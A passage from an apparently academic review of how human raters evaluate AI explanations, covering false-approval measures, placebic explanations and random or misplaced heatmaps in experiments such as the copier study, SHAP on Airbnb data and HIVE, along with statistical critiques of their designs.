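Let *H* be the share of real explanations that raters approve and *F* the false approval rate, measured here as the share of shuffled explanations they approve. Suppose two groups of clinicians each approve 80% of a hospital model's real heatmaps, but one group approves 60% of the shuffled heatmaps and the other 10%. The table gives three measures of how well each group distinguishes real heatmaps from shuffled ones, with two more invented groups for comparison.

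| Group | *H* | *F* | *H* − *F* | (*H* − *F*)/(1 − *F*) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Discerning | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 2.12 |
| Strict | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Very generous | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The difference *H* − *F* needs the fewest assumptions. If researchers assign real and shuffled explanations at random, it estimates how much approval depends on having the right explanation. But when raters approve nearly everything, the difference has to be small. If *F* is 0.90, it can't exceed 0.10.

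The guessing correction, (*H* − *F*)/(1 − *F*), assumes that raters recognize some share *K* of the real explanations as right and approve the rest at *F*, the rate at which they approve shuffled ones. The approval rate for real explanations is then *H* = *K* + (1 − *K*)*F*, and solving for *K* gives the formula. For the generous group, *K* is 0.20/0.40 = 0.50.

The correction also assumes that raters never recognize a shuffled explanation as wrong, which is hard to believe of a competent clinician. If they instead recognize wrong explanations as often as right ones and guess on the rest, *K* equals *H* − *F*, or 0.20. The same answers could therefore mean that the generous group recognized half of the real heatmaps or only a fifth of them.

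The third measure, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". The theory assumes that every explanation gives the rater some impression of fit, and that the rater approves when the impression exceeds a personal threshold. It also assumes that impressions of real and shuffled explanations each follow a bell curve with the same spread. The measure d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations.

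Researchers calculate it as d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. This gives 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 for the generous group and 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12 for the discerning group.

If these assumptions hold, the generous, strict and very generous groups are about equally good at telling real heatmaps from shuffled ones and differ mainly in their thresholds. The guessing correction, however, puts the very generous group far ahead of the strict one. Because the two measures can disagree this much, researchers should report *H* and *F* as well as any summary measure. With a five-point scale, they can partly check d′ by calculating it twice, first counting only 5 as approval and then counting both 4 and 5. The two values should be roughly the same. The formula gives no finite value if *H* or *F* is exactly 0 or 1, which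 happens easily in small studies.

Small studies also leave a lot of uncertainty. With 100 independent ratings of each kind, the generous group's difference of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.08 to 0.32. With 20 of each, the interval is about −0.08 to 0.48, which includes zero. Several ratings from the same clinician are not independent, so the true uncertainty would usually be larger.

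A low score on any of these measures can mean either that the raters can't tell good explanations from bad ones or that the real explanations are bad. Researchers can tell which by adding explanations they know to be right, such as explanations of a simple model they built to follow a known rule.

### Telling the causes apart

Shuffled explanations reveal rater generosity whatever its cause. A rater who approves another patient's heatmap counts towards *F* whether they did so out of politeness, haste or a habit of agreeing, so *F* alone can't show which of these was the cause. Reversed wording can isolate the habit of agreeing, called acquiescence, and a study can combine it with shuffling. Half of the clinicians would see "This heatmap fits the patient" and half "This heatmap does not fit the patient", and both groups would rate real and shuffled heatmaps.

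Suppose 60% approve the shuffled heatmaps by agreeing with the first statement, and 50% by disagreeing with the second. By Hill and Roberts's method, acquiescence accounts for 5 of the 60 points, and the other 55 have some other cause. Krosnick found an average gap of about 10 points between wordings, so ordinary acquiescence would explain only a small part of a false approval rate as high as 60%.

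If acquiescence adds the same 5 points to the real heatmaps as to the shuffled ones, it cancels out of *H* − *F*. But if people acquiesce mostly when they are confused, it may add more to whichever heatmaps confuse them more. Researchers can check this by comparing the wording gap for real and shuffled heatmaps.

The other causes call for different changes to the study.

| Suspected cause | Change that should lower the false approval rate |
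|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Reverse the statement, or offer a forced choice |
| Wish to please | Hide who made the explanations, or attribute them to someone else |
| Haste | Pay for time and not per task, and shorten the session |
| Vague text | Require descriptions that rule something out |
| Belief bias | Choose wrong explanations that clash with what raters expect |

The shuffled explanations can change how people rate. Clinicians who notice one absurd heatmap may become suspicious of all the others, so *F* could be lower than it would be in an ordinary study. Showing real and shuffled heatmaps to separate groups reduces this problem but requires more raters.

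A shuffled comparison can also miss belief bias. With the hospital model that relies on the times of blood tests, a kidney specialist would probably approve the unfaithful creatinine heatmap and reject one from a patient with healthy kidneys, which would produce a high *H*, a low *F* and an excellent d′. To detect the bias, researchers need to use a model they know behaves unexpectedly and show raters both the true explanation and the one they would have guessed.

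## Experiments with explanations that say nothing

### From a copier to a nutrition app

The word "placebic" comes from a field experiment on favours. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had an experimenter wait in a New York university library until someone was about to use the copying machine, and then ask to go first. The experimenter asked some people only "May I use the xerox machine?" and with others added "because I'm in a rush" or "because I have to make copies". The last has the form of a reason but adds no information, since people use a copier to make copies. The experimenter had 5 or 20 pages, and the favour counted as small if the other person had more pages than the experimenter and large if they had fewer.

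| Request | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people often respond to the structure of a request without taking in its content, at least when little is at stake. In another of their experiments, 40 secretaries received a memo whose only instruction was to return it to a room that did not exist. Nine of the ten whose memo followed the usual office style returned it, compared with 60% of the other 30.

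The copier result is famous but weak. The gap between 60% and 93% is a difference of five people. Fisher's exact test, which suits groups this small, gives p = 0.08, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. When the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) combined small and large favours in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, agreement rose from 37.5% without a reason to 50% with the empty one, a difference of 12.5 points with a standard error of about 11. Gelman also complains that later writers turned the result into a rule that any reason works, although the empty reason made no difference to large favours.

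*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) reports three more studies at copying machines. Two of them, with 42 and 96 people, did not replicate the original result. In the other, people agreed less often after "because I don't want to wait" than after "because I feel really sick", so they evidently noticed what the reason was. Folkes used different wordings, so these were not exact repeats. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

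People can also agree to a request without approving of the reason for it. Nobody asked the people at the copier whether "because I have to make copies" was a good reason, and some may have thought it was silly and stepped aside anyway.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) did ask people what they thought, in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They believe it was the first such study of an intelligent system. Their 30 participants used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic ones; for example, the app asked for age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The other ten read what the app calculated from these details and how certain a recommendation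 was.

Only two of the people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw placebic explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Eight people in each of the two groups with explanations agreed that the explanations' scope and content were "just right". By that measure, the false approval rate was 80%, the same as the approval rate for real explanations. Since only ten people saw placebic explanations, the 95% confidence interval for the false approval rate runs from about 49% to 94%.

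Nobody without explanations chose the salad, while four people did in each of the other groups. The placebic explanation seems to have changed people's behaviour, but it did contain a reason to overrule the mother's tastes, which the people without explanations never saw. The placebic group had read that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation", and the four who chose salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. The app's only grounds for this promise were that the algorithm had calculated the recommendation.

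### Ratings and test scores

In two later experiments, Shymanski, Brue and Sen gave participants a test as well as a questionnaire. In the chess experiment of *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, people recruited online practised on up to ten puzzles and then tried up to five more without help. The puzzles taught the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and the pin, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it.

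When people made a wrong move during practice, an assistant recommended the right one. One group got only the recommendation. Another also got a placebic reason, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third got the recommendation with a useful reason, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The researchers wrote all of the reasons.

They scored each puzzle as 1/√(moves × seconds), so that fewer moves and less time gave a higher score. The average test score was 0.129 with useful reasons, 0.110 with none and 0.102 with placebic ones. Someone who solved a puzzle in the minimum of two moves would score 0.129 if they took 30 seconds and 0.102 if they took 48.

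On the test, people given useful reasons scored significantly higher than people given placebic ones (p = 0.024), but their advantage over people given no reasons was not statistically significant. During practice, people given placebic reasons had scored significantly higher than people given none. The test analysis covers 208 attempts by 70 people, after the researchers removed 163 that were unfinished, very slow or full of mistakes. They removed about the same share from each group, so the exclusions probably didn't favour any group. But if they treated several attempts by one person as independent, the true p-value is higher.

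The questionnaire had nine statements, three each about satisfaction with the practice, satisfaction with the assistant, and the explanatory power of its reasons. It received 29 responses from the group without reasons, 32 from the placebic group and 35 from the group with useful reasons. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three ratings (p = 0.50, 0.85 and 0.21). If anything, people rated the useful reasons lower for explanatory power.

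In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) repeated the design with 189 people, 63 in each group, and a task that few of them knew much about. Participants chose the age at which a person or couple should claim US Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money over their lives. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best age and how far off they had been. The placebic group might then read that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run", which was already clear from the screen. The group given useful reasons would read that the person had a long lifespan and should therefore file later to get higher monthly payments.

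People then took a test with no explanations and a bonus for accuracy. Those who had practised with useful reasons were off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 2.87 for those who had practised with no reasons and 3.05 for those who had practised with placebic ones. The difference between useful and placebic reasons was significant (p = 0.0025). Useful reasons did not significantly reduce errors compared with no reasons (p = 0.073), but they led to higher bonuses (p = 0.036).

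The two experiments are good evidence that people learn more from a useful reason than from an empty one. However, the participants were learning chess tactics and pension rules, which can be taught well with a reason that doesn't describe how the assistant reached its answer. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether people can recognize a faithful explanation.

### What it takes to show that two ratings are equal

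According to the abstract of *Beyond Satisfaction*, people rated placebic and useful explanations as equally satisfying. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show this, because a study with 63 people per group would detect a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations only about 40% of the time.

To show equality, researchers need an equivalence test. They first decide on the largest difference that would be too small to matter, ideally before they see the data. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a larger true difference in favour of the useful explanation and the other to rule out one in favour of the placebic explanation. At the usual 5% level, both tests succeed only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the limits. Small studies usually fail because their intervals are too wide.

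Shymanski and colleagues ran equivalence tests with a limit of half a point on the seven-point scale. The differences and intervals below are derived from the statistics they report.

| Rating | Useful minus placebic, in points (90% interval) | p for equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant | 0.05 (−0.39 to 0.49) | 0.048 |
| Satisfaction with the practice | 0.33 (−0.09 to 0.75) | 0.253 |
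| Explanatory power | 0.44 (0.01 to 0.88) | 0.416 |

Only satisfaction with the assistant passed, and narrowly. Two of the three statements behind that rating are about whether people enjoyed the assistant or working with it, which has little to do with the quality of its reasons. The statements on explanatory power are about whether the explanations helped, and on these people tended to rate the useful explanations higher. The difference was about 0.3 standard deviations, half the size of the difference in test errors. People may therefore have noticed the better explanations to some extent, which would make their ratings a weaker measure of quality than the test, but one with some value.

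The chess experiment had no equivalence test and was probably too small to pass one. If its ratings varied as much as those in the pension experiment, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, the 90% interval would extend about 0.6 points either side of the observed difference and so exceed the half-point limit even if the two averages were identical. A study would need about 155 people in each group to have an 80% chance of passing when there is no true difference.

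The choice of limit also matters. Shymanski and colleagues used a limit of half a year for test errors, and on that basis they found that people did equally well with placebic reasons and with none. That limit is too generous, because it is almost as large as an effect they consider important, the 0.53-year advantage of useful reasons over placebic ones.

The same problem arises when language models replace human raters. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had two models judge how far off a forecast of electricity use was. The models' average confidence, out of 5, was 3.81 with no written explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with one from a different forecast (a shuffled explanation). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence and its content did not matter. The difference between right and shuffled explanations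 was not significant (p = 0.12), but the difference between shuffled explanations and none also narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

They are more careful about accuracy. They set a range of effects small enough to ignore, and they accept that an effect is negligible only if there is a 95% probability that it lies in this range. For the effect of explanations on accuracy in their first experiment, the probability was only 35%.

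Even if the ratings in the two experiments by Shymanski, Brue and Sen were truly equal, this would not show that the placebic reasons had satisfied people. The researchers predicted in both experiments that placebic reasons would make people more satisfied than no reasons, but they found no significant increase in either. A questionnaire that can't detect whether people received an explanation is unlikely to detect differences in explanation quality.

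The ratings may reflect something other than the quality of the explanations. In the pension experiment, people with smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice (r = −0.39) and found the reasons more explanatory (r = −0.32), perhaps because they credited the assistant with their own success. In the chess experiment, most of the screen blurred whenever a reason appeared, and the researchers suspect that this annoyed people. The pension questionnaire also contained only favourable statements, so a tendency to agree with statements could have raised the ratings in every group.

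### When empty reasons have an effect

Eiband and colleagues found more trust with placebic explanations than with none, while the chess and pension experiments found no clear rise in satisfaction. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) suggest a possible reason for such differences. They argue that an explanation is unlikely to increase trust if people can easily tell whether the output is correct, but may do so if they can't. Users of the nutrition app never found out whether the salad was the best choice, whereas the chess and pension learners saw the right answers during practice. This comparison is only suggestive, because trust and satisfaction are different measures.

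People may also ignore an explanation once they have made up their minds. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked 80 people to guess whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last. Participants then saw the predictions of a supposed AI, which was right half of the time, and could change their answers. Half of the participants also saw "bogus" explanations, made by picking a random line of the lyrics and asking ChatGPT to justify the prediction with it. Unlike a placebic explanation, a bogus one gives the reader new information, but it is made up, much like random importance weights.

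Seven of the 40 people who saw bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw none. Chance could easily produce a difference of three people. When the AI disagreed with them, people in both groups followed it only about 8% of the time on average, which left little room for explanations to reduce the rate. The group with explanations had also done better before seeing the AI's predictions (70% correct against 63%), so its members had less reason to switch.

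The bogus explanations did not make people more likely to follow the AI, but people's stated opinions were more favourable. Among the 31 who completed a trust questionnaire, the median score was −0.22 with bogus explanations and −0.55 without, on a scale from −2 to 2. Of the 23 who commented on the explanations' plausibility, 16 found them at least somewhat plausible and only two called them implausible. Nobody remarked that some explanations praised the singer's delivery, although the AI supposedly knew only the artist, country and lyrics. A study that measured only plausibility would have made these explanations look good.

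Spillner and colleagues suspect that committing to an answer first made people reluctant to change it. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) later compared this procedure with showing people the AI's suggestion immediately. According to Lukassen and colleagues, the experiment showed that how much people say they trust the AI does not always match how much they rely on it.

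The effect may also depend on the person. Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The Drawback of Insight*, showed 225 people 60 blurred pictures with labels from a simulated AI, which labelled 48 of them correctly. People saw the label alone, with a placebic reason ("because it looks like a trophy"), or with a meaningful reason that mentioned a gold-coloured cup and a white square base. Those who were less comfortable with technology, or who scored higher on neuroticism, agreed more with the bare labels than with labels with a reason.

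This pattern was about as strong for placebic reasons as for meaningful ones, so these people may have been reacting to the extra text more than to its content. Pias and colleagues do not report agreement separately for the 12 wrong labels, so it is unclear whether the people who agreed more were also easier to mislead.

The apparent source of an explanation may also matter. For *In AI We Trust?* (2021), Bingjie Liu had 491 people use a website that claimed to detect fake news or assess personality, following rules either written by humans or learned by a machine. The site gave no explanation, a placebic one or a real one. Shymanski and colleagues report that placebic explanations reduced uncertainty and increased trust only when they seemed to come from a human. They describe a similar result from Lee and colleagues (2022), who found that placebic explanations made human moderators of online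 comments seem less biased, but not AI moderators.

These summaries should be read with some caution, because Shymanski and colleagues also write that placebic reasons strongly increased agreement in the experiment by Pias and colleagues, and that paper does not report this. If the pattern is real, the copier result may not carry over to AI systems, since the person at the copier was asking another person for a favour. It would also mean that raters could be more generous towards explanations they believe a human wrote, so a comparison of human and machine explanations should hide the source of each one.

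## Experiments with random or wrong highlights and importance scores

A careful reader can see that "because the algorithm takes them into account" is an empty reason, but a chart of random importance scores can look exactly like a real one. Researchers can therefore use random scores and misplaced highlights to keep an explanation's appearance constant and measure how much of its apparent benefit comes from its content.

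### Chance and random scores as baselines

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) recruited 796 people online to judge models that predict the nightly price of Airbnb listings. In each of ten trials, participants saw two models' predictions for the same listing and how far off each prediction was. For each model, they also saw a bar chart ranking features, such as the number of bedrooms, by importance. They then picked the model they thought would be more accurate on new listings.

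One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The researchers tested both on New York listings, where the Los Angeles model did worse, so the New York model was the right answer. Someone who guessed would be right half the time.

Each person saw only one of four kinds of chart. Two showed the weights of simple regression models (ridge and lasso), one showed SHAP scores, and one showed random weights in the same style. Some people judged models with 19 numeric features (the "dense" data), and others judged models with eight more, such as room type (the "sparse" data).

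| Scores shown | Correct, dense data | Correct, sparse data | Sparse data: points above chance | Sparse data: points above random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% | 10.2 | – |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% | −3.3 | −13.5 |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% | 4.3 | −5.9 |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 19.5 | 9.3 |

On the sparse data, people with SHAP scores did 19.5 points better than chance but only 9.3 points better than people with random scores, so about half of SHAP's apparent benefit also appeared with scores that carried no information. Over both data sets, people were right 61.6% of the time with SHAP and 54.8% with random scores, which makes SHAP's benefit 11.6 points over chance but 6.8 over random scores. The ridge charts on the sparse data look useless compared with chance and harmful compared with random scores.

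Dinu and colleagues suggest that people shown random scores picked the model with the lower error on the screen, even though the instructions had warned that this model would not necessarily be the better one. This would have given the right answer for five of the ten dense listings and six of the ten sparse ones, very close to the observed accuracies of 49.5% and 60.2%. They call this explanation speculation and say it needs its own experiment.

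The suggestion holds only if nearly everyone took the shortcut. If people follow the displayed error on a share *q* of trials and guess on the rest, their expected accuracy on the sparse data is 0.6*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*), or 0.5 + 0.1*q*, so an accuracy of 0.602 means that *q* is about 1. That is possible, since the random charts gave people little else to go on. It would also be easy to check, because people would have been right almost every time on six listings and wrong almost every time on the other four. If they weren't, something else on the screen must have helped them.

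Whatever the reason, 50% was the wrong baseline for the sparse data, because people would score that by guessing without looking at the screen. The random group's score is a better baseline, since that group saw everything except a real explanation.

With about 100 people per group and ten answers each, the 95% confidence interval around the 9.3 points would run from about 5 to 13 if all answers were independent. The true uncertainty is larger because everyone in a group judged the same ten listings, and the listing affected the answers more than almost anything else in the study.

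The groups also judged different models. On the sparse data, the two models behind the SHAP charts had test scores of 0.65 and 0.29, while the two ridge models had 0.61 and 0.46. The wider gap may have made the better model in the SHAP pair easier to spot from the predictions alone. The paper lists no separate models for the random charts. If those charts came with a more evenly matched pair, the 9.3-point difference overstates SHAP's advantage.

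An earlier study with a similar task also found that explanation methods did not always clearly outperform random explanations. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) showed people the words or phrases that two models had supposedly relied on and asked which model was more reasonable. Confident right answers scored 1 and confident wrong ones −1. On Amazon reviews, the best of seven methods averaged 0.07 and random words 0.02, a difference that was not statistically significant. On abstracts of scientific papers, the best method did outperform random words, averaging 0.12 compared with −0.11.

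### Random text of the same length

Random words from a document can be informative. If a random selection from a film review includes "terrible", the reader will guess that the review is negative, and guessing becomes easier as more words are selected. A fair control for highlighted text therefore has to be the same length as the real highlights.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, compared a model's word selections with random ones on 100 film reviews. Their model selects 10% to 50% of a review's words and uses only those to classify the review as positive or negative. People saw either the model's selection or a random one of the same length, with all other words hidden, and guessed whether the full review was positive or negative.

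When shown 10% of the words, people were right 61% of the time if the model selected the words and 63% if they were selected at random. The model's selection did better when people saw more of the text. For negative reviews, the F1 score (which penalizes both missed reviews and false alarms) rose from 0.61 to 0.78 as the model's selection grew from 10% to 50% of the text. With random words, it rose from 0.62 to 0.70. About half of the rise therefore also occurred with random words, but without that control, all of it would have looked like a benefit of longer explanations.

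The result at 10% is best read as a tie. Shen and colleagues report a significant difference between the two selections (p = 0.02), but their test compared how often people chose each label, not how often they chose the right one.

The control should also match the real highlights in form. In another task, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni showed people only three fragments of a scientific abstract and asked for its field. Random single words scored 0.07 and random phrases of two to four words scored 0.29. Two established methods, LRP and DeepLIFT, both scored 0.26 when they selected single words, which is well above random words but slightly below random phrases. When they selected phrases, they scored 0.44 and 0.38, above the random phrases. LIME scored 0.70 with single words, far above both controls.

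People can do well on both tasks without learning how the model works. Shen and colleagues used only reviews the model had classified correctly, so anyone who could tell what the reviewer thought could also predict the model's classification. An explanation method can score well by selecting words typical of a class, whether or not the model relies on them.

### Heatmaps that ignore the model

An uninformative explanation can also do worse than no explanation. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran three experiments on image classifiers with 1,150 people in total. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for seven new images. One group saw no heatmaps while studying, and six groups saw heatmaps from real methods. The last group saw maps of what naturally draws the eye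 in each image, calculated without the model, to check whether heatmaps help merely by making people more engaged.

Colin and colleagues divided each group's accuracy by the accuracy of the group that saw no heatmaps, so a score above 1 means the heatmaps helped. The uninformative map scored 0.95 on huskies and wolves, 0.94 on two species of fox, and 1.02 on leaves. They conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than no explanation.

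Their data support this only weakly. On the huskies and wolves, people averaged 58.6% with the uninformative map and 61.6% without it. With about 30 people per group, a three-point gap could easily be due to chance. On the foxes, the eight groups did not differ significantly, and on the leaves, the uninformative map did no harm.

On the huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, scored 1.34, far above the control, a map that ignored the model. On the foxes, the six real methods scored between 0.90 and 1.00, so people learned no more from them than from the control. Colin and colleagues argue that heatmaps show people where to look but not what to look for. For example, if a model tells two foxes apart by the shape of their ears, an accurate heatmap marks the ears of both without indicating that their shape matters.

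People may also ignore heatmaps when they can see the model's answer. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, had people estimate ages from photographs with the help of a model. Seeing the model's predictions made people more accurate. Adding heatmaps had no significant effect on their accuracy or their trust in the model, whether the heatmaps came from an accurate model, came from an inaccurate one or were random.

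Highlights sometimes affect how people use a prediction, but not necessarily by informing them. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, a task on which unaided people do little better than chance. Their model was right 87% of the time. When people saw its predictions, highlighting important words improved their accuracy about as much as telling them that the model was very accurate. The highlights may therefore have worked mainly by encouraging people to follow the model. Such encouragement can work even when it is unjustified, since people also trusted the predictions more when told the model's accuracy, even if the stated accuracy was poor.

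### Heatmaps that are partly wrong

Real heatmaps are rarely perfect or random. Baer and colleagues tested intermediate cases in their forward simulation experiment, where a heatmap marked the part of a curve that decided a simulated AI's answer. For some groups, they moved the highlight sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right part. After the test, they also asked people to describe the pattern the AI used.

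| Share of the highlight in the right place | Mean accuracy on the test | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower with 70% and 55% correctness than with 100%. It did not drop significantly between 70% and 55% correctness, and the researchers could rule out a drop of 10 points or more, their threshold for a meaningful difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. This result therefore doesn't establish that people tolerate an error of 15%.

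With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many others stayed near chance, a split the averages don't show. With 70% or 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Errors in the heatmap seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to use it, rather than made everyone slightly worse.

Even at 55%, more than half of the highlight was in the right place, so someone who already knew the rule could probably have used many of these heatmaps. The harm may have come earlier, when people had only 20 training curves to discover the rule from. Baer and colleagues had no group without heatmaps and acknowledge that they can't tell whether the poorer heatmaps were useless or misleading. A group with randomly placed highlights would also have been informative. Because the curves were meant to be unreadable without a heatmap, 50%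 is a reasonable guess for how such a group would have scored, but the Airbnb experiment shows that such guesses can be wrong.

People's opinions changed less than their performance. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% correctness 40% still agreed, and at 55% correctness 37% did, although both groups performed little better than a coin toss. The ratings did fall as the heatmaps got worse, so they carried some information about quality.

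Self-ratings were less informative about individuals. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, they correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 across the five statements that people rated, but the correlation was weak among people who predicted well and absent among the rest. In the other groups, the correlations were mostly near zero.

For the two lowest levels of correctness, luck partly explains why the correlations were close to zero. If everyone guesses on 20 curves, luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 11 points in their scores. The observed values were 13.1 and 12.5 points, so most of the differences between people were luck, which no questionnaire could have predicted. The group with 85% correctness is better evidence because its standard deviation was 17.9 points, well above what luck would produce, but most of its correlations were also close to zero. With about 50 people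 per group, each correlation has a margin of error of almost 0.3, so a larger study is needed to confirm this finding.

### Explanations of wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people tell if a model's prediction is correct, using photographs of birds that few people can identify. Participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation but without the name of the species, and judged whether the prediction was correct. Some saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM or BagNet, and others saw explanations from ProtoPNet or ProtoTree, which match parts of the photograph to similar patches from earlier photographs.

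| Method | Correct predictions that people accepted | Wrong predictions that people accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

Across the tests, including two more on everyday images, people accepted about 60% of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

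The explanations were real, and a heatmap can accurately show what led a model to the wrong bird, so the 60% rate of belief in wrong predictions is not a false approval rate. It also doesn't show that the explanations persuaded people, because the study had no group that saw no explanations. Kim and colleagues left out such a group because, without the species names, its members would have had no relevant information. But the group would have shown how often people call a prediction correct when they have no evidence either way. If that rate were also 60%, the explanations had no effect on belief in wrong predictions.

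In the main task, people saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and chose the one they thought was right, so they couldn't simply agree with the model. With Grad-CAM heatmaps of birds, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right but 26.4% when it was wrong, about the 25% expected from guessing. When the model was wrong, people could still identify its own choice 53.6% of the time. The heatmaps helped them see which species the model favoured, but not whether it was mistaken.

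Participants also rated their understanding of the method on a five-point scale. The average rating was 3.8 after the task and fell to 3.5 once they saw their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody said they had done better. Most studies collect ratings before participants find out how they did, so those ratings are probably higher than they would be afterward.

### When people notice that an explanation is bad

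People object to some bad highlights. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed 60 students 40 photographs of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated classifier. Some students saw boxes around distinctive features such as ears and snouts, others saw boxes around the background or a nondescript patch of fur, and a third group saw no boxes. The labels were right 95% of the time for half the students and 70% for the other half.

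The students rated the boxes on ears and snouts as much better explanations. Those who saw the meaningless boxes also underestimated the classifier's accuracy, although they could easily check every label. They predicted significantly more mistakes on 50 new photographs than either of the other groups did. Boxes on ears and snouts did not make the classifier seem more accurate than no boxes did.

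The bad highlights in this study were almost as easy to notice as they could be. People know what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and they can see that a box around a tree doesn't show it. The researchers had also tested the boxes on 14 other people and revised or dropped any that these people did not clearly see as good or bad. The study therefore shows how people react to an obviously bad highlight, but not how often they would notice a real method's errors.

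The students were also generous in giving high ratings to boxes that didn't explain any model's behavior, such as one around a dog's snout. They could tell meaningful boxes from meaningless ones, but the researchers had drawn both kinds by hand, without using a model, so neither was a faithful explanation.

The effect of explanations on trust may depend on how well the model performs. In a thesis at the University of Twente, Papenmeier found that nonsensical explanations could reduce trust in a classifier with good or moderate accuracy. Good explanations could not make people trust a bad classifier, perhaps because people who can see a model's mistakes don't need an explanation to distrust it.

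To notice a bad explanation, people need an expectation that it can contradict, and familiar images do not always provide one. Everyone has judged ages from faces, but the random heatmaps in the experiment by Chu and colleagues did not significantly reduce trust, possibly because people have no firm idea of which part of a face shows its age, so hardly any highlight looks wrong. The students did have such an expectation for cats and dogs. Baer and colleagues deliberately prevented one by using unlabelled curves, and over a third of the people with the worst heatmaps still said they understood the AI.

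Expertise can give people such expectations. Baer and colleagues describe a study by Morrison and colleagues in which people identified birds with the help of an AI. Incorrect explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts. A highlight's appearance can also affect how people rate it, regardless of its accuracy. In a study by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, some raters marked down phrases that ran across the end of a sentence. When explanations were of similar quality, raters also preferred the one with more highlighted text.

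People notice when an explanation conflicts with their own expectations, which can also lead them to reject a faithful one. The husky and wolf classifier that Colin and colleagues used had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. A faithful heatmap for it highlights the snow, much like the boxes that Nourani and colleagues' students disliked. Grad-CAM heatmaps still helped participants a great deal, because participants had to predict the classifier's answers and could see those answers while they studied. If participants had only rated how sensible the heatmaps looked, they might have rated them poorly.

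The opposite error, a heatmap that looks right but doesn't reflect the model, may be common. *Feature salience* (2026) reports experiments on images with added watermarks or altered brightness. All the attribution methods gave the watermarks high importance, whether or not the model had learned to use them. For all but one method, brightening parts of an image also produced much higher importance scores than darkening them. The paper concludes that, in this setting, the scores mainly reflect how much a feature stands out.

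If this holds more widely, real heatmaps will often highlight what catches a person's eye, much like the map that Colin and colleagues used as an uninformative control. Raters would have little reason to object to these heatmaps, but a randomized-model control could expose the problem.

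## Experiments with written reasons, citations and reasoning traces

A language model can write a fluent reason for almost any answer, so poor writing rarely reveals a wrong answer. In the heatmap experiments, people objected to highlights that clashed with their expectations, but a confident, mistaken explanation of chemistry may not clash with anything a non-chemist expects.

### Reasons for right and wrong answers

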